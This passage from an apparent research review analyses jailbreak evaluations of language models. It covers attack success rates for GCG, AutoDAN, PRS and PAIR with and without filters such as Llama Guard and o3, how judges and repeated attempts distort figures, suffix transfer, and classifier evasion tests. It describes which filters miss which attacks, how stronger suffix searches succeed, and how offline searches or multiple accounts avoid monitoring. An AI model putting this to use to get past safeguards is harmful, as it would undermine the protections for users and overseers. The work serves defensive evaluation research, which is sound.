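The detection rate on plain harmful requests is an equally poor substitute for $1-q$. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter blocked 24% to 37% less when the harmful prompts contained a jailbreak.

The formula $u\,q$ does not apply to defences that alter the prompt. These defences can raise an attack's success rate. In *SoK*'s results, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 13% to 2% but raised that of ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages, from 23% to 89%.

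### Seven models and six filters

The largest comparison of attacks with and without filters is by Xin and colleagues (*Findings of the ACL*, July 2026). They merged five existing benchmarks and removed requests that overlapped in meaning, which left 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They tested five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, plus GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

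The study tested ten attacks and six filters: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, PromptGuard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was asked whether a text was harmful. PromptGuard and InjecGuard are small classifiers for jailbreaks and injected instructions. GradSafe checked only the prompt, and the others checked both the prompt and the answer.

Xin and colleagues found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks would work in practice. They based this conclusion mainly on comparing each attack's success rate without a defence with its pass rate, the share of all 417 attempts in which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

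A pass rate that includes failed attacks is not a system ASR, but it does set limits on it. Attempts that succeed and also pass can't outnumber either the successes or the passes. If the two shares add up to more than 100%, some attempts must belong to both. This gives

$$\max(0,\;u+p-1)\;\le\;\text{system ASR}\;\le\;\min(u,\;p)$$

AutoDAN, which mutates hand-written jailbreaks, succeeded on 98% of requests to Mistral-7B, and 13% of its attempts passed Llama Guard. At most 2% of the attempts failed, so at least 11% both succeeded and passed, and the system ASR was between 11% and 13%.

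On Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN's undefended ASR was only 17%, and 35% of the attempts passed Llama Guard. The system ASR could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if the filter stopped every successful attack, to 17%, if it stopped none of them.

The gap between the limits is the smallest of $u$, $1-u$, $p$ and $1-p$, so the limits are close together when the attack almost always or almost never succeeds, or when the filter passes nearly everything or nearly nothing. The limits for the three attacks most closely related to GCG are below. PRS combines a hand-written prompt with a random search for a suffix. It appears in the paper as "Adaptive", although nobody had adapted it to these filters.

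| Attack and model | Undefended ASR | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Mistral-7B | 98% | 35–37% | 11–13% | 3–5% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna-7B | 88% | 26–38% | 0–9% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, Llama-2-7B | 17% | 0–17% | 0–17% | 0% |
| PRS, Vicuna-7B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRS, Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 0–14% | 0–1% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter, Vicuna-7B | 49% | 0–21% | 0–6% | 0–1% |

The published rates are fractions rounded to two decimal places, so each limit may be off by about a percentage point. A few of the published entries also contradict each other. For one attack on GPT-4-Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 92% of the prompts, so at most 8% could pass, but the pass rate in the same row is 21%. None of the entries used for the limits above has this problem.

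For strong attacks on weakly protected models, the fall is large and certain. PRS's success rate fell from 98% to about zero with any of the three filters, and Llama Guard stopped more than four fifths of AutoDAN's successes on Mistral. The evidence is much weaker for models that already resisted most attacks. Xin and colleagues coloured a pass rate green if it was below the undefended ASR and red if it was above, and cited the large number of green entries as a sign that filters work. A green entry proves a fall, because the system ASR can't exceed the pass rate, but the filter hasn't necessarily failed where the entry is red. For example, one attack never succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B, so its system ASR was zero with every filter, whatever its pass rate.

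The same problem affects their explanation for the high pass rates on the two Llama models. They suggest that successful attacks on these models are stealthier. But most attacks on these models failed, and an output filter should let the resulting refusals through, so pass rates would be high even if the successful attacks were as easy to detect as on other models.

The paper also charts detection separately for successful attacks, which is the comparison needed to find $q$, but only for Mistral-7B. Several attacks on that model succeeded on more than 90% of requests, and the limits were already close together.

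### The price of the low pass rates

"Detected by at least one filter" is a generous standard. A service has to choose its filters before it knows which attack will come, and some of the filters in this study would have been unusable. These are their results on plain harmful requests and on the matched harmless ones:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
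| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard had some of the lowest pass rates in the study, often zero, but it also blocked every matched harmless request. Its low pass rates are therefore no evidence that it can recognise a jailbreak, because a program that blocked all input would have done as well.

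The configuration may be partly to blame. PromptGuard estimates separate probabilities for jailbreaks and injected instructions, and Xin and colleagues added the two together. Meta recommends the classifier especially for third-party text, where any instruction is suspicious, but a normal user's request is also an instruction. In *SoK*'s tests, the same classifier had a fairly low false positive rate but let through 94% of the prompts from TAP, while Xin and colleagues' version blocked at least 94% of them. A detection rate for PromptGuard therefore means little without the exact settings.

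The main conclusion mostly holds even without PromptGuard, because o3 generally let through less than 10% of an attack's prompts. However, o3 also blocked about 58 of the 417 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 14%. It took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent per conversation, whereas Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. Llama Guard blocked about 25 of the harmless requests, but it let through more than 40% of the prompts from some attacks.

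The harmless requests were deliberately hard to distinguish from harmful ones. For example, a question about how bomb technology has evolved over recent decades was the harmless counterpart of a question about how to make a bomb. Ordinary traffic contains few such questions, so Llama Guard and o3 would probably have lower false positive rates in a real service.

The study also has no results for GCG. PRS and AdvPrompter, which it does test, produce suffixes too, but a PRS prompt contains a long hand-written template and an AdvPrompter suffix is readable, so a filter might respond to them differently than to GCG prompts. The GCG results in *SoK* and in Du and colleagues' tests of WildGuard partly fill this gap, and both indicate that a good classifier can stop most ordinary GCG prompts. Xin and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the attacks in their study were not designed to get past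 filters, so their results apply only to existing attacks reused unchanged.

### An earlier comparison

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, published an earlier set of results that includes GCG. Their benchmark has 100 harmful requests, a fixed judge and a public collection of the attack prompts, so that other researchers can test a defence on exactly the same strings. They replayed four attacks against three defences. These are the success rates on Vicuna-13B:

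| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| Hand-written template | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| PRS | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

The perplexity filter removed almost all of GCG's successes and had practically no effect on the other three attacks. SmoothLLM also reduced GCG's rate to a few per cent, but most of the successful PAIR and PRS attacks still worked. Both results fit how the defences work, since the perplexity filter detects improbable text and SmoothLLM disrupts strings that fail when slightly altered.

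GCG succeeded 17% of the time against erase-and-check, more often than against the two simpler defences, although erase-and-check was designed to stop suffixes. The defence removed up to 20 tokens and used Llama Guard to check the shortened prompts. The 17% success rate is compatible with the defence's certificate, which does not cover plain requests that the filter misses. Llama Guard may have missed some of these requests. In a separate test of judges in the same paper, Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful answers that human experts had identified.

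The perplexity filter let through only about 4% of GCG's successes on Vicuna, but 10 of 13 on Llama-3-8B in *SoK*'s test. Both studies used Llama-2-7B to compute perplexity, took their requests from JailbreakBench and apparently set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain requests. The difference must therefore come from the suffixes or from details of the two programs. Even for a well-defined filter, a reader can't take the value of $q$ from one study and apply it to another model.

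Without a defence, GCG succeeded on only 3% of requests to Llama-2-7B. Chao and colleagues attribute such low figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge than in the original GCG study. Each defence lowered the rate to 0% or 1%, but a drop of two or three requests is too small to show which defence is better. The PRS results are more informative because PRS succeeded on 90% of requests to the same model without a defence. Its rate fell to 0% with SmoothLLM, 25% with erase-and-check and 73% with the perplexity filter.

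Some of the falls on commercial models probably have causes other than the defence. PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 71% to 17% when the researchers added the perplexity filter, but the same filter stopped none of its successes on Vicuna. The researchers replayed each prompt that had worked earlier, and a commercial model does not always answer a repeated prompt in the same way. Replaying the prompts without any defence would show how much of the fall comes from the filter.

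Two tests of SmoothLLM on these requests gave fairly similar results, although Robey and colleagues changed 5% of the characters and Chao and colleagues changed 10%. Averaged over the four target models, GCG's success rate was 1.5% in Robey and colleagues' test and 2% in Chao and colleagues' test. PAIR's was 21% and 20%, respectively.

Chao and colleagues called replay possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and said it gives only a lower bound on the worst case. They hoped that easy access to the defences in their benchmark would help others design attacks against those defences. All four of their target models are now old, so the table is mainly useful for comparing kinds of attack and defence.

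### Several filters together

Many services use more than one check. For two filters, the relation becomes

$$\text{system ASR}=u\;q_1\;q_{2\mid 1}$$

where $q_1$ is the probability that a successful attack passes the first filter and $q_{2\mid 1}$ is the probability that it then passes the second. If both filters miss the same attacks, $q_{2\mid 1}$ is close to 1 and the second filter adds little.

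Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of this kind in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They ran 19 attacks on six undefended models, chose five attacks to represent the rest, and measured how far 15 defences lowered the success rates of those five on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The five included PRS and DSN, but not GCG. Like GCG, DSN uses gradients to find its prompts.

Their main measure is the relative fall in ASR, averaged over the attacks. For a defence that only blocks, this fall equals $1-q$, so an 80% fall means that one successful attack in five still gets through. They also measured the change in answer quality on ordinary instructions, using Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. This is a selection:

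| Defence | Average fall in ASR | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter on the prompt | 19% | −8.9% |
| WildGuard on the prompt | 80% | −9.6% |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 67% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard on the answer | 71% | −6.8% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on the answer | 84% | −7.4% |
| Two filters on the prompt, two on the answer | 95% | −7.8% |

The perplexity filter did poorly because only some of the five attacks contain improbable text. When checking answers, Llama Guard and WildGuard each let through about 30% of the successful attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would let through about $0.33\times 0.29\approx 10\%$. Together they let through 16%, so the two classifiers tend to miss the same attacks. Multiplying separately published miss rates would therefore make a layered defence look better than it is.

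The combination of four filters also lowered success rates on two newer models, by an average of 92% for GPT-5.4-mini and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 200 requests from HarmBench. It wrongly blocked 8.0% and 7.2% of 250 harmless prompts, many of them near the boundary of what a model should refuse. A lighter combination of two prompt filters lowered success rates by 90% and 85%, and wrongly blocked only 1.2% of the harmless prompts on either model.

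An average relative fall doesn't show how often each attack succeeded without the defence, since a fall from 4% to 1% counts as much as one from 80% to 20%. The average also includes successes that the attack did not cause. Luo and Han counted a request as a success if any of several attempts worked. When they sent Vicuna the plain harmful requests up to 15 times each, it gave a harmful answer to 83% of them, compared with 100% for GCG. A filter that detects harmful requests would therefore lower the success rate on Vicuna almost as much even if nobody had added a suffix.

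On newer commercial models GCG had little success even without a filter. These were the rates for GCG suffixes and for plain requests with the same number of attempts:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 40% | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Plain request | 7% | 22% | 56% | 7% | 5% |

The GCG suffixes roughly doubled the success rate for GPT-4o but did not raise it for Claude Sonnet 4, where PRS succeeded on 44% of requests. A defence tested only on GCG prompts for Claude Sonnet 4 would have almost no successful attacks to block, and the test would not show how well it works against PRS, the stronger attack.

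### Changes in the ranking

In the JailbreakBench results, no single ranking of the four attacks holds for all three defences. GCG succeeded more often than PAIR on undefended Vicuna, far less often with SmoothLLM or the perplexity filter, and more often again with erase-and-check. The ranking changes because a defence can stop a much larger share of one attack's successes than of another's.

The limits on system ASR prove a similar reversal in the results of Xin and colleagues. On GPT-4-Turbo without a filter, PRS succeeded on 97% of requests and ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside a harmless-looking task, on 90%. With OpenAI's moderation filter, PRS fell to about zero, while ReNeLLM's rate must have been between 22% and 32%. Xin and colleagues concluded more generally that attacks with an openly harmful prompt are easy to stop, while attacks that disguise their meaning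 are harder to stop.

In *SoK*'s tests on Llama-3-8B, the second most successful of nine attacks was LLM-Fuzzer, a program that varies hand-written jailbreaks. Its success rate fell from 49% to 0% when WildGuard checked the prompts, and GCG's fell from 13% to 2%. The rate for MultiJail, a set of harmful requests translated into Bengali, stayed at 4.4%, which made it more successful than the other two attacks once the filter was added.

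Rankings can also change without a defence. When Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on undefended models, translation into rarely used languages ranked first with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and last with a stricter judge, as its average success rate fell from 96.0% to 2.7%. A change of rank is therefore good evidence about a defence only if the judge, the requests and the number of attempts stayed the same, as they broadly did within each of the three comparisons above. An undefended rate from one paper can't be compared with a defended rate from another unless these conditions match.

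Unstable rankings make it hard to choose which attacks to test when there are too many to test them all. Luo and Han chose five representatives by success rate on undefended models, which left out GCG because PRS and DSN had higher averages. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks that do well against particular defences. Choosing by success rate on defended models would avoid the problem, but they judged that running every attack against every defence would take too many resources. They report falls of 85% to 100% for their recommended combinations on the two newer models, but these figures apply only to the five chosen attacks, and one of the other 14 might pass the filters more often.

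## What else makes a published figure too high or too low for a real system?

Safeguards are one reason a published attack success rate (ASR) can differ from the risk to a real service. The rate also depends on how the researchers scored the answers, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they made the suffix for the model they attacked.

### Answers that only look like successes

The simplest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with human judgement. The study applied 17 kinds of jailbreak to four models and had five people rate 1,361 answers from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a complete success. On average, the phrase search gave scores 0.484 higher than the human ratings. It also ranked the attacks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the jailbreaks it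 rated most effective tended to be among those that people rated least effective.

An answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless. An earlier study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and showed the beginning of what looked like a bomb-making tutorial. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the complete answers, they found no usable information about explosives.

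Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

StrongREJECT's "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and its other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A vague answer that isn't a refusal and gets 0.25 on both of those scales has a final score of 0.25, whereas a phrase search would count it as a full success. StrongREJECT's scores were on average only 0.012 higher than the human ratings.

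GCG can produce empty successes too, because its search rewards only an opening that agrees to the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an attack with universal suffixes, each optimised on 25 harmful requests. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models complied but wrote about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their average StrongREJECT scores were 0.049 and 0.026, compared with 0.286 for Llama-3.1-8B under the same procedure.

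### Judges that miss harm or see too much of it

Trained classifiers and language models judge answers better than a phrase search, but they make mistakes in both directions. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is harmful, and the judge has recall $r$ (the share of harmful answers it flags) and precision $P$ (the share of flagged answers that are harmful), then

$$\text{reported ASR}=\pi\,\frac{r}{P}$$

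The reported figure is too high when recall exceeds precision and too low when precision exceeds recall.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. The last column below follows from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
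| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The same answers could therefore support a claim that the attack works more than half the time or that it hardly works at all. Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false successes but does not add the harmful answers the judge missed, so the result is still too low for the three language models.

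Their poor recall is not typical of language models as judges. Wei, Shang and Bai (2026) measured recall on 2,000 labelled answers in *Evolving Security in LLMs* and found 89% for Llama-3.1-8B and 87% for GPT-4o. Their instructions to the judge included a definition of a jailbroken answer, which generally improved recall. Gao did not tune the instructions and acknowledges that the wording may explain part of the poor recall. In the test by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation model had a recall of only 23%. Using it as the judge would have given an ASR of about 11% for a set in which people considered 47% of the answers jailbroken.

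Errors can also cancel out and leave a total that looks right. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. One set had 330 answers and no refusals, so the judges had to separate useful answers from useless ones. People counted 73 of them as successful attacks. Based on its published error rates, JailbreakBench's method flagged about 85, of which only about 55 were among the 73. It would have reported an ASR of 26% instead of 22%, a small error, even though about a third of the successes it counted were wrong. If one attack produces more answers that mislead the judge than another does, a comparison between the two could be badly wrong.

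The most accurate method, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of answers in the first set and 95.2% in the second. The JADES team also created the first set, which may favour their method, but another team created the second. Mu ran five of the six methods with the same language model, so the results compare the methods rather than the exact judges that earlier studies used.

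Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But the researchers had first run a StrongREJECT judge and kept only the answers it flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The result therefore shows how well judges can check another judge's positive verdicts. It does not mean that half of all verdicts in a normal study are wrong.

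The human labels also differ in what they measure. Souly and colleagues judged an answer by how much it would help an attacker, whereas Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would fail. A confident but wrong recipe could count as a success under the second standard and as nearly worthless under the first.

### Does the attack make the answer worse?

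Few researchers can check whether a bomb design would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers and marked them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they rewrote arithmetic problems to be about bombs and other forbidden subjects, which triggered the model's own refusals. If $U_0$ is the accuracy before the refusals were added and $U_J$ is the accuracy among the questions that the jailbroken model answered, the jailbreak tax is

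$$\frac{U_0-U_J}{U_0}$$

The tax differed greatly between attacks and was not clearly related to how often they succeeded. PAIR lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, which would take it from 94% of problems solved to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, several attacks obtained an answer in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Stronger models may lose less capability when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues saw no such trend across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues found one across five Claude models (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of biology and other science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning.

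The choice of attacks probably explains some of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

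With GCG suffixes, the loss of answer quality was close to zero on every Claude model. This is plausible, because a suffix leaves the question in plain words and the model has nothing to decode. But the test questions were harmless, so the models would have answered them anyway. The suffixes came from an existing collection and may have had no effect on Claude, which would also explain the small loss. The result is a reason not to lower a GCG success rate on a strong model to account for poor answer quality, but it does not show that the suffixes would have obtained a harmful answer.

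### One attempt or many

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=1\%$ and $k=100$, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A study that takes one answer per request would report an ASR of 1%, which greatly understates the risk from someone who can repeat the request.

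The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 10 out of 100 requests each succeed on 10% of attempts and the other 90 never succeed. The average for one attempt is still 1%, but the ASR after 100 attempts is only about 10%, because only those 10 requests can ever succeed. The increase in ASR over repeated attempts therefore has to be measured, since it can't be calculated from a single average.

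Some studies make the opposite choice and count a request as a success if any of many attacks worked. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. The best single method had an average StrongREJECT score of about 0.74 on each model. Taking the best answer to each request from all 37 methods raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. These higher averages apply to an attacker with a large collection of jailbreaks, enough time and a way to recognise the best answer, but they do not measure how often any particular attack works.

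More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100, the same as in the first example. The study would then report a high ASR for a model that had never given a harmful answer.

Schwinn and colleagues found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that generates up to 10,000 answers per request and lets a judge select from them. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If a report gave the number of attempts and the success rate after each one, readers could choose the figure that fits their own service.

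### Suffixes on models they were not made for

The 2023 GCG study reported transfer to GPT-3.5 in up to 87% of cases, which made suffixes look like a general key to language models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They made suffixes with the same combinations of source models as in 2023, used Llama Guard as the judge, and measured

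$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\text{ASR with suffix}-\text{ASR without suffix}$$

with negative values set to zero. The subtraction removes requests that a weakly protected model would have answered anyway.

Transfer was inconsistent. The suffixes worked on some models whose developers had only fine-tuned them on example answers. On three models with further safety training based on preferences between answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β, the average increase was zero. Suffixes did not transfer reliably in either direction between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the original results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, so they object to the word "universal" and not to the 2023 measurements.

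Later tests mostly found low rates on newer models. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports transfer rates of 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for GPT-4. The suffixes were developed on Llama 2, where they succeeded on only 9% of requests. These transfer rates are well below those of 2023, but the earlier suffixes were developed on different models, so the decline does not prove that OpenAI had repaired its models.

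The most recent figures come from prompt injection against AI agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They worked in 22% to 30% of cases on two versions of the much larger Qwen3-235B, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was somewhat higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7% for universal suffixes. The test included only cases in which the suffix had worked on the source model, so failed optimisation cannot explain the low rates.

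When a suffix fails on a new model, other suffixes may still work on it. The search lowered the loss only on the source model, so it could not have found a string that works only on the target. Ball and colleagues made the attack more successful by using their statistics on what makes suffixes transfer, which also suggests that results from an arbitrary suffix understate how well a selected one could work.

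*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) shows how much the search can matter. The target was Llama-3-8B, trained with SecAlign to resist prompt injection. Universal suffixes from standard GCG never succeeded, even with a larger computing budget. A stronger search against the same model found a suffix that succeeded in 75.3% of cases on the first attempt, and nearly always within five.

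Direct attacks can fail for the same reason. When Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama-2-13B-Chat itself, the ASR rose by only four percentage points on average. They stress that this doesn't rule out better suffixes. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG results for Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88% on the same benchmark, and attributes the spread largely to chance in the search. Differences between judges and computing budgets probably add to it.

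A low transfer rate is a fair estimate of the risk from people who copy old suffixes, but it underestimates the risk from anyone who has the target model's weights or can run a long search using only the model's answers.

### Open weights, APIs and chat products

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the relevant figure is the undefended ASR, which only defences in the weights can lower. Further training can remove even those defences. Nikolić and colleagues used it to undo the refusals they had added to Llama 3.1, and the model kept nearly all its accuracy. Those refusals were artificial, so the experiment does not show how hard it is to remove a developer's own safety training. But Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a public model whose makers had removed that training from the open model Mixtral, and Dolphin often gave detailed harmful answers without a jailbreak. Even a correct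 GCG success rate can therefore understate the risk from an attacker who runs the model privately, because easier methods than a suffix are available.

A company can also host an open-weight model behind filters. Its customers use the model and filters together, but an attacker can download the same weights and search for a suffix offline. The system ASR from a white-box attack on the model and its filters would be a sensible figure for this service, and a transfer rate from another model would be too low.

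One customer of a commercial API may add its own input filter, while another using the same model relies entirely on the provider. A provider's filters also differ between its models. Of the five Claude models that Zhu and colleagues tested, only Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so a result for one of these three does not apply to the two without them.

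Outsiders rarely know which of these safeguards were active during a test. Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI might have used hidden filters or patched the models against known suffixes. If an attack fails on such a service, the cause may be the model itself, a filter or a patch for one particular string. An attacker could respond to each differently.

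A chat product may also monitor accounts and close those that send many harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. A benchmark that sends each prompt once and ignores such measures leaves out a real obstacle. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $b$. The probability of a success before the ban is

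$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

With invented values of $p=1\%$ and $b=5\%$, this is about 17%. An attacker with one account would then have a much lower chance of success than the 63% for 100 unpenalised attempts, and would need about six accounts on average to succeed once.

How much a ban helps depends on where the attacker searches for the suffix. A black-box search sends the service a large number of requests, many of which fail and may be noticed. A transfer attack does all its searching on a downloaded model, so the service receives no requests until the attacker tries the finished suffix. Account monitoring can do little against someone who needs only one or two attempts.

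### Tests of safeguards in use

The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is more informative than a success rate, because a single one can get answers to nearly every question in a field. Anthropic's testers spent 1,736 hours on its latest published classifiers without finding one. If discoveries occur at a constant average rate, this implies with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least about 580 hours on average. The bound applies to people of similar skill working in the same way.

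Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested their 28 jailbreaks against the classifier the company was using. Fifteen came from outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and five from experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart. The researchers applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests, sent the resulting prompts to the three protected Claude models, and counted how many exchanges the classifier let through.

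Most of the jailbreaks, including the GCG suffixes, had evasion rates near zero. Some of the ciphers had evasion rates of 52% to 92%, but they reduced the model's accuracy on the harmless test questions by about a third. One jailbreak from the expert testers reached 84% on two of the models and lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%.

The automated black-box attack that UK AISI had announced in February 2026 did far better than the rest. The classifier let through 92% to 100% of its exchanges, so it blocked at most two of the 25 requests on any model. The loss of accuracy was below 5%.

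These evasion rates are upper limits on the system ASR, because they include any refusals that the classifier correctly let through. The number of harmful answers among the 25 was not reported. The rates also measure the classifier alone, so they do not show whether account monitoring would have stopped an outsider during the search.
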